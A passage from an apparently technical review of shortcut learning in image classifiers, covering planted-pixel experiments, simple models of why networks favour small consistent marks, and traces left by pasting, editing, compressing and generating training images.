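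- The global mark was a fixed pattern of faint noise over the whole image, with a different pattern for each class. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

With either mark, ResNet-56 and VGG-11 had very high accuracy on the congruent test and low accuracy on the incongruent test. Because 70% of the training images had no mark, the networks also had to learn something about the objects, and they could classify unmarked images. But they followed the mark when it contradicted the object, which a neutral test alone would not have shown.

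Dagaev and colleagues then trained a tiny network on the same images, reasoning that it could learn the marks but not much about the objects. When they trained the large network, they multiplied each image's loss by a weight of 1 − p, where p is the probability the tiny network assigned to the correct class. An image with p = 0.6 therefore had a weight of 0.4, forty times the weight of an image with p = 0.99.

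The weights distinguished marked from unmarked images with 91.53% accuracy for the line and 90.4% for the noise, so the tiny network learned both marks about equally well. Weights from a full-sized network were only about 70% accurate, the same as calling every image unmarked. After training with the tiny network's weights, the full-sized network had similarly high accuracy on all three tests.

They also suggest treating a tiny network's success as a warning that the data may contain a shortcut. On handwritten digits with a characteristic colour for each digit, a one-layer network scored 97.0% and a large one 99.9%. On digits without the colours, the same trained networks scored 61.7% and 38.4%. But the one-layer network can reach 90.8% on ordinary digits without relying on colour, so a good score from a simple network is weak evidence of a shortcut unless people know how hard the task is.

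### Comparisons of architectures

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared convolutional networks, multilayer perceptrons (which connect every pixel to every unit of the first layer), and vision transformers (which divide the image into patches and learn how to combine information from all of them). The mark was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels, in a different place for each class. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN, and two collections of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

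All three kinds of network were almost perfect on test images with the square and much worse on those without it. The vision transformers lost the most accuracy and the convolutional networks the least. Networks relied more on the square when they were trained for longer or with a higher learning rate, which makes a network change its parameters in larger steps.

Other experiments don't support a firm ranking of architectures. Wu and colleagues tested two small vision transformers, which scored 17.95% and 18.21% on unaltered images after training with the single pixel. The convolutional networks ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 scored 15.56% and 11.45%, but LeNet-5, a much older and smaller convolutional network, scored highest at 22.19%. All these scores are close to the guessing rate, so their order probably doesn't mean much. DenseNet-121 was also one of the more resistant networks when Alberti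 and colleagues marked one class, but it was the worst when Wu and colleagues marked all ten.

Network size made little difference to accuracy on unaltered images. Wu and colleagues trained six versions of one convolutional network, with 0.37 million to 145.84 million parameters, and accuracy ranged from 14.74% to 21.75% with no clear trend.

The kind of labels may matter more. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022) compares a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary labels with a model trained like CLIP, to match images with text. Both models learned from more than 200,000 chest X-rays, and the text for the second came from radiologists' reports. The labels covered five conditions, each with its own symbol to stamp on images. In training, 81% of the images had the symbols for the conditions the patient had, 9% had the symbols for the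 conditions the patient did not have, and 10% had none.

Palepu and Beam tested the models on 234 X-rays from a second collection, then trained them further on about 2,200 unmarked X-rays from that collection and tested them again. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), averaged over the five conditions. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and always ranking the two the wrong way round gives 0.

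| Model | Neutral | Congruent | Incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no symbols in training | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Labels only, symbols in training | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| The same, after further training | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Images and text, no symbols in training | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| Images and text, symbols in training | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| The same, after further training | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

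The model trained with symbols did as well on unmarked X-rays as the model trained without them. It must have learned to recognise the conditions, probably because nearly a fifth of its training images had no correct symbols. But when an X-ray had a symbol that did not match the condition, the model almost always went by the symbol. The unmarked test images came from a different collection, so testing on outside data would not have revealed the fault either.

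Matching images with text reduced the problem but didn't solve it. An AUC of 0.165 is far worse than guessing, so that model was also following the symbols most of the time. The improvement to 0.648 after further training is large, but the comparison isn't entirely even, because the image-and-text model got a new output layer at this stage while the other model kept the one trained with the symbols. The result also comes from a single 2022 model, so it's weak evidence about the much larger vision-language models in use now.

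### Larger images

Alberti and colleagues suspected that a single pixel would not be enough in larger images. In rough trials on part of ImageNet, they seemed to need more altered pixels for the same effect. Wu and colleagues later needed only one pixel per image, using 224-by-224-pixel images from 100 ImageNet classes. ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 76.18% to 9.68%, and DenseNet-121's fell from 75.14% to 11.48%. Random guessing would give 1%. Wu and colleagues had searched for an effective pixel and marked every class, which may explain why one pixel was enough.

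Even these images are much smaller than camera photographs, which people usually shrink before training. Reducing a photograph from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 224 by 224 replaces about 240 pixels with one. If the software averages each group, a single white pixel among black ones brightens the new pixel by about one level out of 255. The white pixel in the invented example of 2,000 photographs could therefore almost disappear before training began. If the software instead keeps one pixel from each group, the white pixel either survives intact or vanishes.

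Alberti and colleagues point out that JPEG compression can also destroy a one-pixel mark. Larger marks are harder to destroy. Palepu and Beam's symbols still misled the networks even though the training software had randomly cropped, flipped and blurred the X-rays.

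## Why training favours a small, consistent mark

In the planted-mark experiments, networks relied on a single pixel even though they could have classified the images from the objects in them. A model with two features shows how this can happen.

### A two-feature model

Let the label y be +1 for "target" and −1 for "no target". The first feature, x₁, is the mark. It equals 3y, so it is +3 in every image with the target and −3 in every other image. The second feature, x₂, represents the visible evidence of the target. It equals y in 95% of images and −y in the rest.

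The model is logistic regression, a neural network without hidden layers. It computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts "target" when f is positive. The margin m = y·f is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows with the model's confidence. The loss on each image is the two-class cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^(−m)).

Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. A step of size s adds s times the average of σ(−m)·y·xᵢ to each weight wᵢ, where σ(−m) = 1/(1 + e^m) is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label.

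Both weights start at zero, so this probability is 0.5 for every image. The average of y·x₁ is 3, and the average of y·x₂ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The first step therefore gives weights of 1.5s and 0.45s. The mark now adds 3 × 1.5s = 4.5s to every margin, while the target feature adds 0.45s when it agrees with the label.

When s = 1, the margin after one step is 4.95 on most images and 4.05 on the 5% where the target feature is wrong. The model then gives the wrong label a probability of only 0.7% in the first case and 1.7% in the second, and the next step shrinks in proportion. That step adds 0.006 to the target's weight, compared with 0.34 if the mark were absent.

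| Steps | Mark's weight | Target's weight, with the mark | Target's weight, without the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 0.49 | 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 2.86 | 0.76 | 2.94 |

The target's weight rises more in two training steps without the mark than in 1,000 steps with it. In the example of the 2,000 photographs, a camera picture has no white pixel, so x₁ is −3. After 1,000 steps, a camera picture that clearly shows the target scores −8.6 + 0.8 = −7.8, and the model classifies it as "no target" with high confidence.

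The model overestimates accuracy when the artefact is absent. If a test image had x₁ = 0, the prediction would depend only on the remaining weight of 0.76 and would be right 95% of the time, yet real networks often do little better than chance on neutral tests. This is probably because the model is given x₂ ready-made, whereas a real network has to build its evidence of the target over several layers, all of which receive the same shrunken gradients.

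### Reliability and ease of extraction

After the first training step, the mark contributes ten times as much as the target feature. A feature of strength a that agrees with the label in a fraction p of images contributes ½·s·a²·(2p − 1). Of the tenfold difference, a factor of 9 comes from the mark's greater strength and only 1.11 from its greater reliability. Even a mark that agreed with the label in 80% of images would contribute 2.7s, six times as much as the more reliable target feature.

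With enough training, logistic regression would correct that. If the two features make their mistakes independently, the loss is lowest when the 80%-accurate mark contributes 1.4 to the score and the target contributes 2.9. Networks with hidden layers correct it less reliably.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied the two properties separately, calling them predictivity (how well a feature indicates the label) and availability (how easily a model can extract it). Each of their artificial examples combined two features in a list of 100 numbers, and they made a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. They then compared how much a trained network relied on each feature with how much the best possible classifier would.

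When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive, for instance when it was correct 85% of the time and the other feature 90%. Adding layers made the bias worse. Models without a non-linear function between their layers showed little bias, which is consistent with the logistic calculation.

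Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide two-layer networks. The network is biased towards the more amplified of two features if that feature also has the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. A feature that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, and one that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, so the network is biased towards the less predictive feature if it is amplified more than about 1.24 times as much as the other. The derivation uses several approximations, and it gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

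In an image test, the researchers drew a circle and a square at random positions and used each shape's colour to encode one feature. ResNet-18 relied on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive. They found a similar effect in Waterbirds, a dataset of composite pictures showing birds on land and water backgrounds. Shrinking the visible background or removing its colour improved the network's accuracy on birds whose background didn't match their habitat.

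A single pixel is the smallest shape an image can contain, and its size is a handicap, but it is easy to extract because it is consistent and has strong contrast. The circle and the square moved around, so the network had to find each shape before it could use the colour. A pixel that never moves needs no search, and a single weight on one input can detect it. This fits the finding of Wu and colleagues that a fixed position did more damage than a fixed colour.

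### Simplicity bias

Multiplying a feature by a constant is only one way to make it easier to use. Ordinary training also tends to find simple solutions, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. A feature with all positive examples on one side of zero needs one piece, while a feature whose values form seven bands that alternate between the classes needs six.

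The bias can be extreme. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above each photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above each photograph of a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, classified these images perfectly. Shuffling the photographs between images hardly changed the networks' outputs, but shuffling the digits changed them greatly. One of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy without the digits, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

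In another test, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while 49 complex features were each right every time. Small networks reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple feature, but only about 95% when it was present, even on test data from the same source. When the researchers scrambled the simple feature, accuracy fell to chance. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training brought the complex features into use.

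Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer on a simplified dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later gave a more general definition and proof for such networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. By this measure, the white pixel is about as simple as a feature can be, since a single cut-off on one number separates the classes. The number of pieces needed to recognise a pasted object from its pixels is hard to count, but it is surely much larger.

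### Gradient starvation

The shrinking gradient in the two-feature model is called "gradient starvation". Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for cases where the most frequent features in a dataset prevent a network from learning others that are equally informative. They also showed that, under strong assumptions, the time a network needs to reach a given confidence is inversely proportional to the size of the input, so an input three times as large takes about a third of the time.

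*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two interacting features of unequal strength in very wide networks trained with cross-entropy.

Their simplest demonstration uses points on a plane in two interlocking curved groups. At first no straight line separates the groups, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the researchers move the groups apart just enough to leave a narrow straight gap, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer didn't change this, nor did weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training) or a different optimiser.

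Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the whole book by following the arrows. They accept that the network learns the arrows but object that it doesn't also learn chess.

If starvation is the cause, keeping the margins from growing should help. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty of (λ/2)·f² on the network's outputs and tested it on coloured digits. The colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in testing. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The network still learned the colour, but also learned the shapes. The researchers tuned the method with access to the test images, so 68.4% is optimistic.

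The same approach raised the lowest accuracy of any group from 40% to 83% on photographs of celebrities, where very few of the blond people were men.

In both tests, some training images contradicted the shortcut. The penalty would not help if the mark matched the label in every training image. In the two-feature model, the penalised loss is lowest at the same margin for every image. The mark alone could then give every image that margin, so the best weight for the 95% target feature would be zero.

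One result doesn't fit the two-feature model. Suhail and Sethi suggest that higher learning rates increased reliance on their white square because fast training favours easy patterns. But in the model, step size hardly matters. When the mark's weight reaches 1.5, the target's weight is 0.43 with very small steps and 0.45 with one large step. If the effect is general, its cause is probably in the hidden layers.

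### When the target is always right

So far the mark has been either simpler or more reliable than the target. Now suppose the target feature is always right and the mark is right only 90% of the time. In the two-feature model, endless training would reduce the mark's share of the score to zero, because only the target can classify every image. Real networks still rely on such marks, and Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) give two reasons in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

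The first reason is that training is slow to reduce the mark's influence. The mark agrees with the label more often than not, so the first step gives it a positive weight. Later steps can remove that weight, but the gradients have shrunk by then. The mark's contribution relative to the target's falls in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so going from 1,000 steps to a million only halves it.

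To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each CIFAR-10 training image, one with a coloured line that matched its class and one with a line that didn't. They then built a second dataset by repeating the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The second dataset contained no new images, but a ResNet trained on it relied more on the line than one trained on the first.

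The second reason is the size of the weights. When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent gradually moves it towards the solution with the smallest weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more images with the target features alone takes larger weights. The model can keep its weights smaller by using the mark for most images and the target features only for the few exceptions.

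They derived a lower bound on the mark's weight from this. Let R be the size of the target weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. A mark of strength 1 gets a weight of at least about 1 − 2√R. If the exceptions need target weights 4% as large as those for all the images, the mark's weight is at least about 0.6. As the exceptions disappear, the bound rises towards 1, the weight at which the mark supplies the whole required margin.

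In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that even a linear model can fail badly. Each of their 1,000 training examples had a mark of strength 10 that matched the label 90% of the time, a target feature of strength 1 that always matched it, and 298 noise values. The model learned to classify every training example correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40% when the researchers reversed the mark's relationship with the label. It had used the mark for most examples and memorised the exceptions from their noise.

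Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found linear models nearly unbiased, probably because their examples had no noise. The examples contained only two features, so a linear model had no way to memorise the exceptions. Real photographs contain a lot of irrelevant detail, which makes them closer to the noisy examples of Puli and colleagues.

### How one pixel reaches the output

The mark can affect the classifier's answer only if the network's layers pass it on. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a convolutional layer has a 3 by 3 pixel filter that multiplies the centre pixel by 1 and each of its eight neighbours by −1/8, then adds the results. The filter gives 0 over an area of uniform brightness and 1 when centred on a white pixel against a black background. If the layer then subtracts 0.5 and sets negative results to zero, most smooth or faintly textured areas give 0 and the white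 pixel gives 0.5.

Pooling layers shrink the resulting grid. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each block, so the 0.5 passes through unchanged if nothing else in its block is larger. Average pooling over 2 by 2 blocks divides an isolated value by four each time, so three rounds reduce 0.5 to about 0.008. A later weight can reverse this reduction by multiplying the value by 64.

Many networks average a final grid of 7 by 7 values before they classify. This dilutes the mark's signal, which becomes a problem when the rest of the image adds noise. If the mark adds 1 at one position and every position varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mark raises the average by 0.020. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.014, so the signal is unreliable. But if an earlier layer has set the noise to zero, a rise of 0.020 is enough to identify the mark every time. A white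 pixel on a dark wall is therefore easier to detect after averaging than one among bright leaves, where no cut-off separates it from its surroundings.

Averaging over the whole grid also discards position, which matters if the mark's position indicates the class. A network that connects every grid position directly to the output keeps this information, since each position has its own weight. The network that Dagaev and colleagues used to detect shortcuts worked this way, with a single layer of four 3-by-3 filters and no pooling. Networks that average can still pick up position from the zeros that software usually adds around an image's border, because these change the filters' results near the edge.

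### Pretraining, augmentation and larger datasets

The two-feature model also suggests when Branwen is right that pretraining and augmentation protect against this fault.

Pretraining makes the target easier to extract. Suppose it raises the target feature's strength from 1 to 3, the same as the mark's. After one step of size 1, the target contributes 4.05 to the margin and the mark 4.5, a much more even split. But almost all the remaining loss comes from the 5% of images where the target feature is wrong and the mark is right. The second step therefore adds 0.06 to the mark's weight and subtracts 0.06 from the target's. Further training on marked images can undo some of what pretraining achieved, as Malhotra and colleagues saw with VGG-16. Hermann and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet still relied too much on the backgrounds behind birds.

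Augmentation helps if it hides or contradicts the mark in some training images. If it sets x₁ to 0 in 20% of the training images, those images still have a small margin after the first step, so they still produce large gradients. The second step then adds 0.079 to the target's weight instead of 0.006. An augmentation that leaves the mark readable in every image does not have this effect.

| Measure | Marks it should weaken | Marks that survived it in experiments |
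|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on other photographs | Those harder to extract than the object | A single pixel (Malhotra and colleagues); traces of a phone's processing (Jackson and colleagues) |
| Random brightness and colour | Overall brightness or tint | Traces of a phone's processing (Jackson and colleagues) |
| Random cropping and mirroring | Marks at the very edge | A single pixel (Wu and colleagues); stamped symbols (Palepu and Beam) |
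| Blanking out random squares | One small mark | Faint noise over the whole image (Wu and colleagues) |

The last row has the strongest evidence, because Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of mark with and without the squares. The rest of the middle column is mostly reasoning, and none of these experiments directly tested a clue based on overall brightness.

A larger dataset doesn't help if it comes from the same production pipeline. Each training step depends on averages over the images, and those are about the same for 2,000 files as for two million. More images may even make the network rely more on the mark, since Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to classify by the target alone grow with the number of images. Variety helps only if it breaks the link between mark and label. Adding a few unmarked sources may not be enough, since Dagaev and colleagues trained networks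 that learned to follow a mark even though most of the training images lacked it.

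## Traces left by pasting, editing and generating training images

Researchers chose the pixels, lines and squares in the planted-mark experiments, but in an ordinary project the tools that make the pictures leave similar marks. Cutting out an object leaves an edge around it, resizing it changes how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, and resaving the file compresses it again. These steps do little harm unless only some classes go through them.

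### The edges of pasted objects

Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, measured how much the edges of pasted objects matter. They wanted a detector that would find particular household products, such as one brand of rice or crisps, draw a box around each one and name it.

To make training images, the researchers took photographs of each product from many angles, used a network to separate the product from its background, and pasted it at a random place in a photograph of a room. Their final training set had about 6,000 of these composites. They tested the detector on real photographs of kitchens, none of which they had used to make the composites.

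The score is mean average precision. For each product, it combines the share of the detector's boxes that are correct with the share of the real products that the detector finds. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The researchers averaged the result over 11 products, and a perfect detector would score 100.

They compared several ways of joining the product to its background. With no blending, product pixels replace background pixels. Gaussian blurring softens the boundary by mixing the two. Each pixel becomes α times the product's brightness plus 1 − α times the background's, where α falls gradually from 1 inside the product to 0 outside. If the product has a brightness of 200 and the background 40, a softened edge might pass through 160, 120 and 80. Poisson blending keeps the differences between neighbouring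 pixels inside the product but shifts their overall level to suit the surroundings, so a pale packet on a dark shelf comes out darker.

Kassel and Werman (2021), in *DeePaste*, repeated most of the comparison and added their own method, which removes a thin strip on both sides of the boundary and uses a network to fill the gap (inpainting).

| Treatment of the edge | Dwibedi and colleagues | Kassel and Werman |
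|---|---|---|
| No blending | 65.9 | 65.2 |
| Gaussian blurring | 68.9 | 69.8 |
| Poisson blending | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| Mixed blending | 72.4 | not tested |
| Mixed blending, with each scene repeated | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| Inpainting | not tested | 73.7 |
| Mixed blending with inpainting, each scene repeated | not tested | 77.8 |

Dwibedi and colleagues' model scored almost 8 points lower when they left the edges untreated than with their best mixture of blending methods. They explain that the model had learned mainly from the boundary and often not from the product's appearance. The effect varied a lot between products. A can of Pringles scored 38.7 without blending and 65.7 with Gaussian blurring, while a brand of cereal scored slightly higher without blending than with the best mixture.

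According to the paper, blending improves the detector, but Poisson blending alone made it worse than no blending, lowering the score for a packet of rice from 57.7 to 20.7. Kassel and Werman noticed that this method often hides large parts of the object, so it may smooth the join while obscuring the product.

Dwibedi and colleagues used the same random seed for every detector, so a gap as small as that between 72.4 and 73.7 could be due to chance. The larger gaps are more reliable, since every score that Kassel and Werman repeated came within a point of the original.

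### Why varying the edge helped

Gaussian blurring replaces the sharp edge shared by pasted products with a shared fade. If the same fade surrounds every product and nothing else in the training images, a network can learn to detect the fade. Cutting out every target with the same soft brush creates the same problem, even if each picture looks natural.

Mixing blending methods makes the pasted edges less consistent. In the version with repeated scenes, the detector trains on three copies of each scene, with the same products in the same positions and only the blending changed. The correct answer is the same for all three, so a rule based on the packaging works on every copy, while a rule based on one kind of edge gives different answers.

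Varying the blending makes the pasted edge harder to use as a clue, but a network could still learn to recognise all the kinds of blending. Dwibedi and colleagues therefore also pasted in other objects, which the detector had to ignore. In an image with three products and three of these distractors, a pasted edge marks a product only half the time. Adding distractors raised the score from 73.7 to 76.2, although the score for one product, a can of tomato sauce, fell by more than 10 points.

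Smoothing the edge well may work as well as varying it. Kassel and Werman's inpainting scored 73.7 by itself, almost the same as the repeated scenes with mixed blending. So varying the edge beat the cruder kinds of smoothing but not inpainting, and combining inpainting with varied edges did best.

The edge was also only one of several influences on the score. When Dwibedi and colleagues stopped letting pasted objects overlap, the score fell by 10.6 points, a larger drop than when they left out blending. A detector trained on real kitchen photographs scored 86.3, and one trained on both kinds of image scored 88.8. Composites can therefore be useful even if they contain traces, particularly alongside real photographs of the same objects.

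These figures probably understate the danger for a simple classifier. A pasted edge could help the detector find a product but not identify it, so the detector still had to learn the packaging. In the example of the 2,000 photographs, the classifier only has to decide whether the target is present, and it could do that from a pasted edge alone.

### When blending made no difference

Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, found no benefit from blending pasted objects into their new backgrounds. Their network had to draw a box around each object and mark which pixels belonged to it. They trained it on COCO, which has 118,000 training photographs and labelled objects in 80 categories. During training, their software picked two photographs at random, resized them, and copied some of the objects from one into the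 other.

The network's average precision was 48.5 for boxes and 42.7 for outlines without pasting, and 50.0 and 43.7 with it. Softening the edges didn't change the scores with pasting. The researchers point out that this contradicts Dwibedi and colleagues, but they don't explain why.

The most likely reason is that the photographs already contained labelled objects before any were pasted in. In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, every product in the composites had a pasted edge. In a COCO photograph with four original objects and four pasted ones, a network that detected objects only by their pasted edges would miss half of them, so it had to learn to recognise objects without such edges. The pasted objects also came from the same collection as the photographs they were pasted into, whereas *Cut, Paste and Learn* took its products and backgrounds from separate collections.

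The COCO network may still have learned to use the edges as an extra clue. The test was neutral because its photographs contained no pasted objects, so a network that had learned to recognise both the objects and the edges could pass it. Ghiasi and colleagues didn't report an incongruent test, which would paste in something that isn't an object, such as a patch of wall, and check whether the network drew a box around it.

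Their result therefore supports adding images made by unblended pasting to a set of real, labelled examples, but not making every example of the target that way while leaving the other class untouched.

### Traces of resizing and warping

An edit can leave a trace even without a visible boundary. In *Detecting Photoshopped Faces by Scripting Photoshop*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied a Photoshop tool that can widen a nose or move the eyes closer together. The team, from the University of California, Berkeley and Adobe, wrote a script that applied this tool with random settings to a large collection of portraits. The script made six altered versions of each face, which gave them more than a million training images.

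People found these alterations very hard to see. Forty participants looked at pairs of original and altered portraits for six seconds each and picked the altered one 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best network's accuracy was 100.0% on the same kind of choice and 97.1% on single portraits.

One possible clue is resampling, in which software resizes or warps part of a picture by calculating new pixel values from the old ones. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness values 10, 30, 20 and 60. Doubling its resolution by inserting the average between each pair of neighbours gives 10, 20, 30, 25, 20, 40, 60, so every second value is exactly the average of the values on either side. An untouched photograph is very unlikely to have this pattern. Wang and colleagues cite earlier forensic methods that searched for such regular relations.

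To find out what their network was using, the researchers also tested it on images of pure noise, one group of which had been altered with the same warping tool. The network's accuracy was only 44.5%, but its average precision, which measures how well it ranked altered images above unaltered ones, was 92.9, where guessing gives 50. The network could therefore detect the warp without any facial features. The low accuracy probably means that a cut-off suited to faces was wrong for noise.

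Very fine detail also mattered, since heavy blurring reduced the network's accuracy to chance. The team then asked a professional artist to alter 50 portraits and uploaded the pictures to Facebook, which compresses them again. The table gives the accuracy of three networks before and after the upload. "Smaller" images were 400 pixels along the shorter side and "larger" ones 700. The augmentation included random compression, resizing methods and colour changes.

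| Network | Scripted edits | Artist's edits | Artist's edits after Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller images, no such augmentation | 97.0% | 89.0% | 57.0% |
| Smaller images, with augmentation | 93.7% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
| Larger images, with augmentation | 97.1% | 90.0% | 55.0% |

The network that did best on freshly edited images did worst after Facebook had processed them. A clue in the fine detail of an image can therefore produce an excellent test score but disappear when somebody shares the picture.

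Wang and colleagues wanted to detect edits, so the trace was their target. If a team edited a tumour into one class of scans and left the other class unedited, the same kind of trace would be an artefact. Inspecting the scans by eye would be a poor check, since people did so badly with the faces.

### Saving a file twice

Another trace comes from JPEG, the most common format for photographs. JPEG divides a picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, which is larger at lower quality settings.

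If a camera rounds one of these strengths to multiples of 10, and an editing program later saves the picture with rounding to multiples of 6, the values 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 become 0, 12, 18, 30, 42, 48 and 60. The values 6, 24, 36 and 54 are now missing, or very rare if small rounding errors fill some of the gaps. All four can occur in a picture compressed only once with rounding to multiples of 6.

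An editor who opens 1,000 JPEG photographs, adds the target and saves them leaves this pattern in all of them, while the unedited photographs don't have it. The trace runs through the whole picture, including areas the editor never touched, and appears even when the software works correctly. Converting all the files to a lossless format afterwards wouldn't remove it, because the rounding has already changed the pixels.

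### Rendered surfaces

Images made with 3D software have no pasted edge, but their surfaces may reflect light unrealistically. In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) trained a detector to recognise eight kinds of vehicle in infrared images. They had no real training images of the vehicles from certain angles, so they rendered some with a game engine.

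The rendered images raised mean average precision from 90.0 to 94.6, but slightly increased confusion between some vehicles, including a civilian SUV and an armoured personnel carrier. The rendered SUV was too smooth, and reflections produced gradients from bright to dark that the real SUV didn't have. After the team made its surface rougher, the detector mistook 24 SUVs for the personnel carrier, down from 57, and mean average precision rose to 95.7.

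This isn't a clean example of a shortcut, because the detector trained on real and rendered images of every vehicle. It probably learned the SUV's appearance poorly because of the reflections. A change that made the images less realistic also helped. The team separately darkened the hot engine of a rendered anti-aircraft vehicle, and the score again rose from 94.6 to 95.7. The new images no longer shared a bright spot with the personnel carrier.

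### A generator used for one class

Generative models can leave traces across the whole picture. Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl (2024), in *The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data*, tested the effect on an industrial problem. The company Authentic Vision sells security labels that reveal a grid-like pattern when peeled off. A classifier has to distinguish intact labels from tampered ones in customers' photographs.

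The researchers had about 240,000 training photographs of intact labels and 20,000 of tampered ones. They also generated artificial photographs with a GAN, which is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real, and a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step. Both turned a clean factory picture of a label into something like a customer's photograph.

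They then trained the same classifier on different combinations and tested it on about 29,000 real photographs. The table shows its accuracy on each class, averaged over five training runs, for images cropped to 128 by 128 pixels.

| Intact labels in training | Tampered labels in training | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 99% | 84% |
| GAN | Real | 12% | 98% |
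| Diffusion | Real | 42% | 96% |
| GAN | GAN | 99% | 69% |
| Diffusion | Diffusion | 88% | 73% |

When only the tampered labels in the training data were real photographs, the classifier called most real photographs "tampered", and essentially all of them when the GAN images were uncropped. Replacing the GAN's tampered labels with real photographs reduced accuracy on intact labels from 99% to 12%, although it should have improved the training data. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to separate real images from generated ones, and it's hard to see what else could produce this reversal.

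The paper reports an average of 76% over the two classes for the diffusion mixture, but 42% and 96% average to 69%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

To see what the generators had left behind, the researchers used the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a combination of waves. For each wave, they calculated

fingerprint = average of log |F(S)| − average of log |F(R)|,

where |F(S)| is its strength in a synthetic image and |F(R)| its strength in a real one. A value of 0 means no difference on average. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 means that the wave is typically twice as strong in the synthetic images.

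The GAN's fingerprint was a clear grid. Wimmer and colleagues think the most likely cause is the way the GAN's layers enlarge an image. One common method spreads each value over three neighbouring positions but moves only two positions before spreading the next. Some positions then receive two contributions and others only one, so a row of equal inputs can come out as 2, 1, 2, 1. Training can reduce this alternation but may not remove it. The diffusion model's fingerprint had a less obvious grid but still contained repeating patterns.

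The fingerprints are a plausible cause of the failure, but there are others. The GAN images were blurrier than the photographs. The GAN also worked with square images 256 pixels wide, so the team had to shrink its output but not the real photographs, and the classifier could have used the traces of that resizing. The team tried to remove the fingerprints from the GAN images. One method raised accuracy on intact labels from 12% to 20%, and another lowered it to 3%. The fingerprints were still visible afterwards, so these results don't show whether the fingerprints caused the failure.

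Wimmer and colleagues also predicted trouble for datasets in which each class comes from a different generator. Their fully synthetic sets come close to testing this, although they didn't combine a GAN class with a diffusion class. They trained a separate generator for each class, and even the two GANs left slightly different fingerprints. This difference may explain some of the drop in accuracy on tampered labels, from 84% to 69%. Lack of variety is another explanation, because the GAN never produced labels with the pattern on only a small part.

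### Generated images that balance a dataset

People sometimes add generated images to remove a shortcut. Suppose a dataset has 95 images of landbirds on land and 5 on water, and 95 images of waterbirds on water and 5 on land. A network could learn the background instead of the bird. Adding 90 generated images of landbirds on water and 90 of waterbirds on land makes each combination equally common, so the background alone no longer predicts the label.

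Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) point out in *From Fake to Real* that the background and the source of the image (real or generated) together still predict the type of bird. Every generated bird on water is a landbird, while 95 of the 100 real birds on water are waterbirds. A network that can recognise generated images could classify real images by their background and reverse the rule for generated ones. It would classify 370 of the 380 training images (97%) correctly without using any features of the birds. On real photographs, it would behave like the original faulty network.

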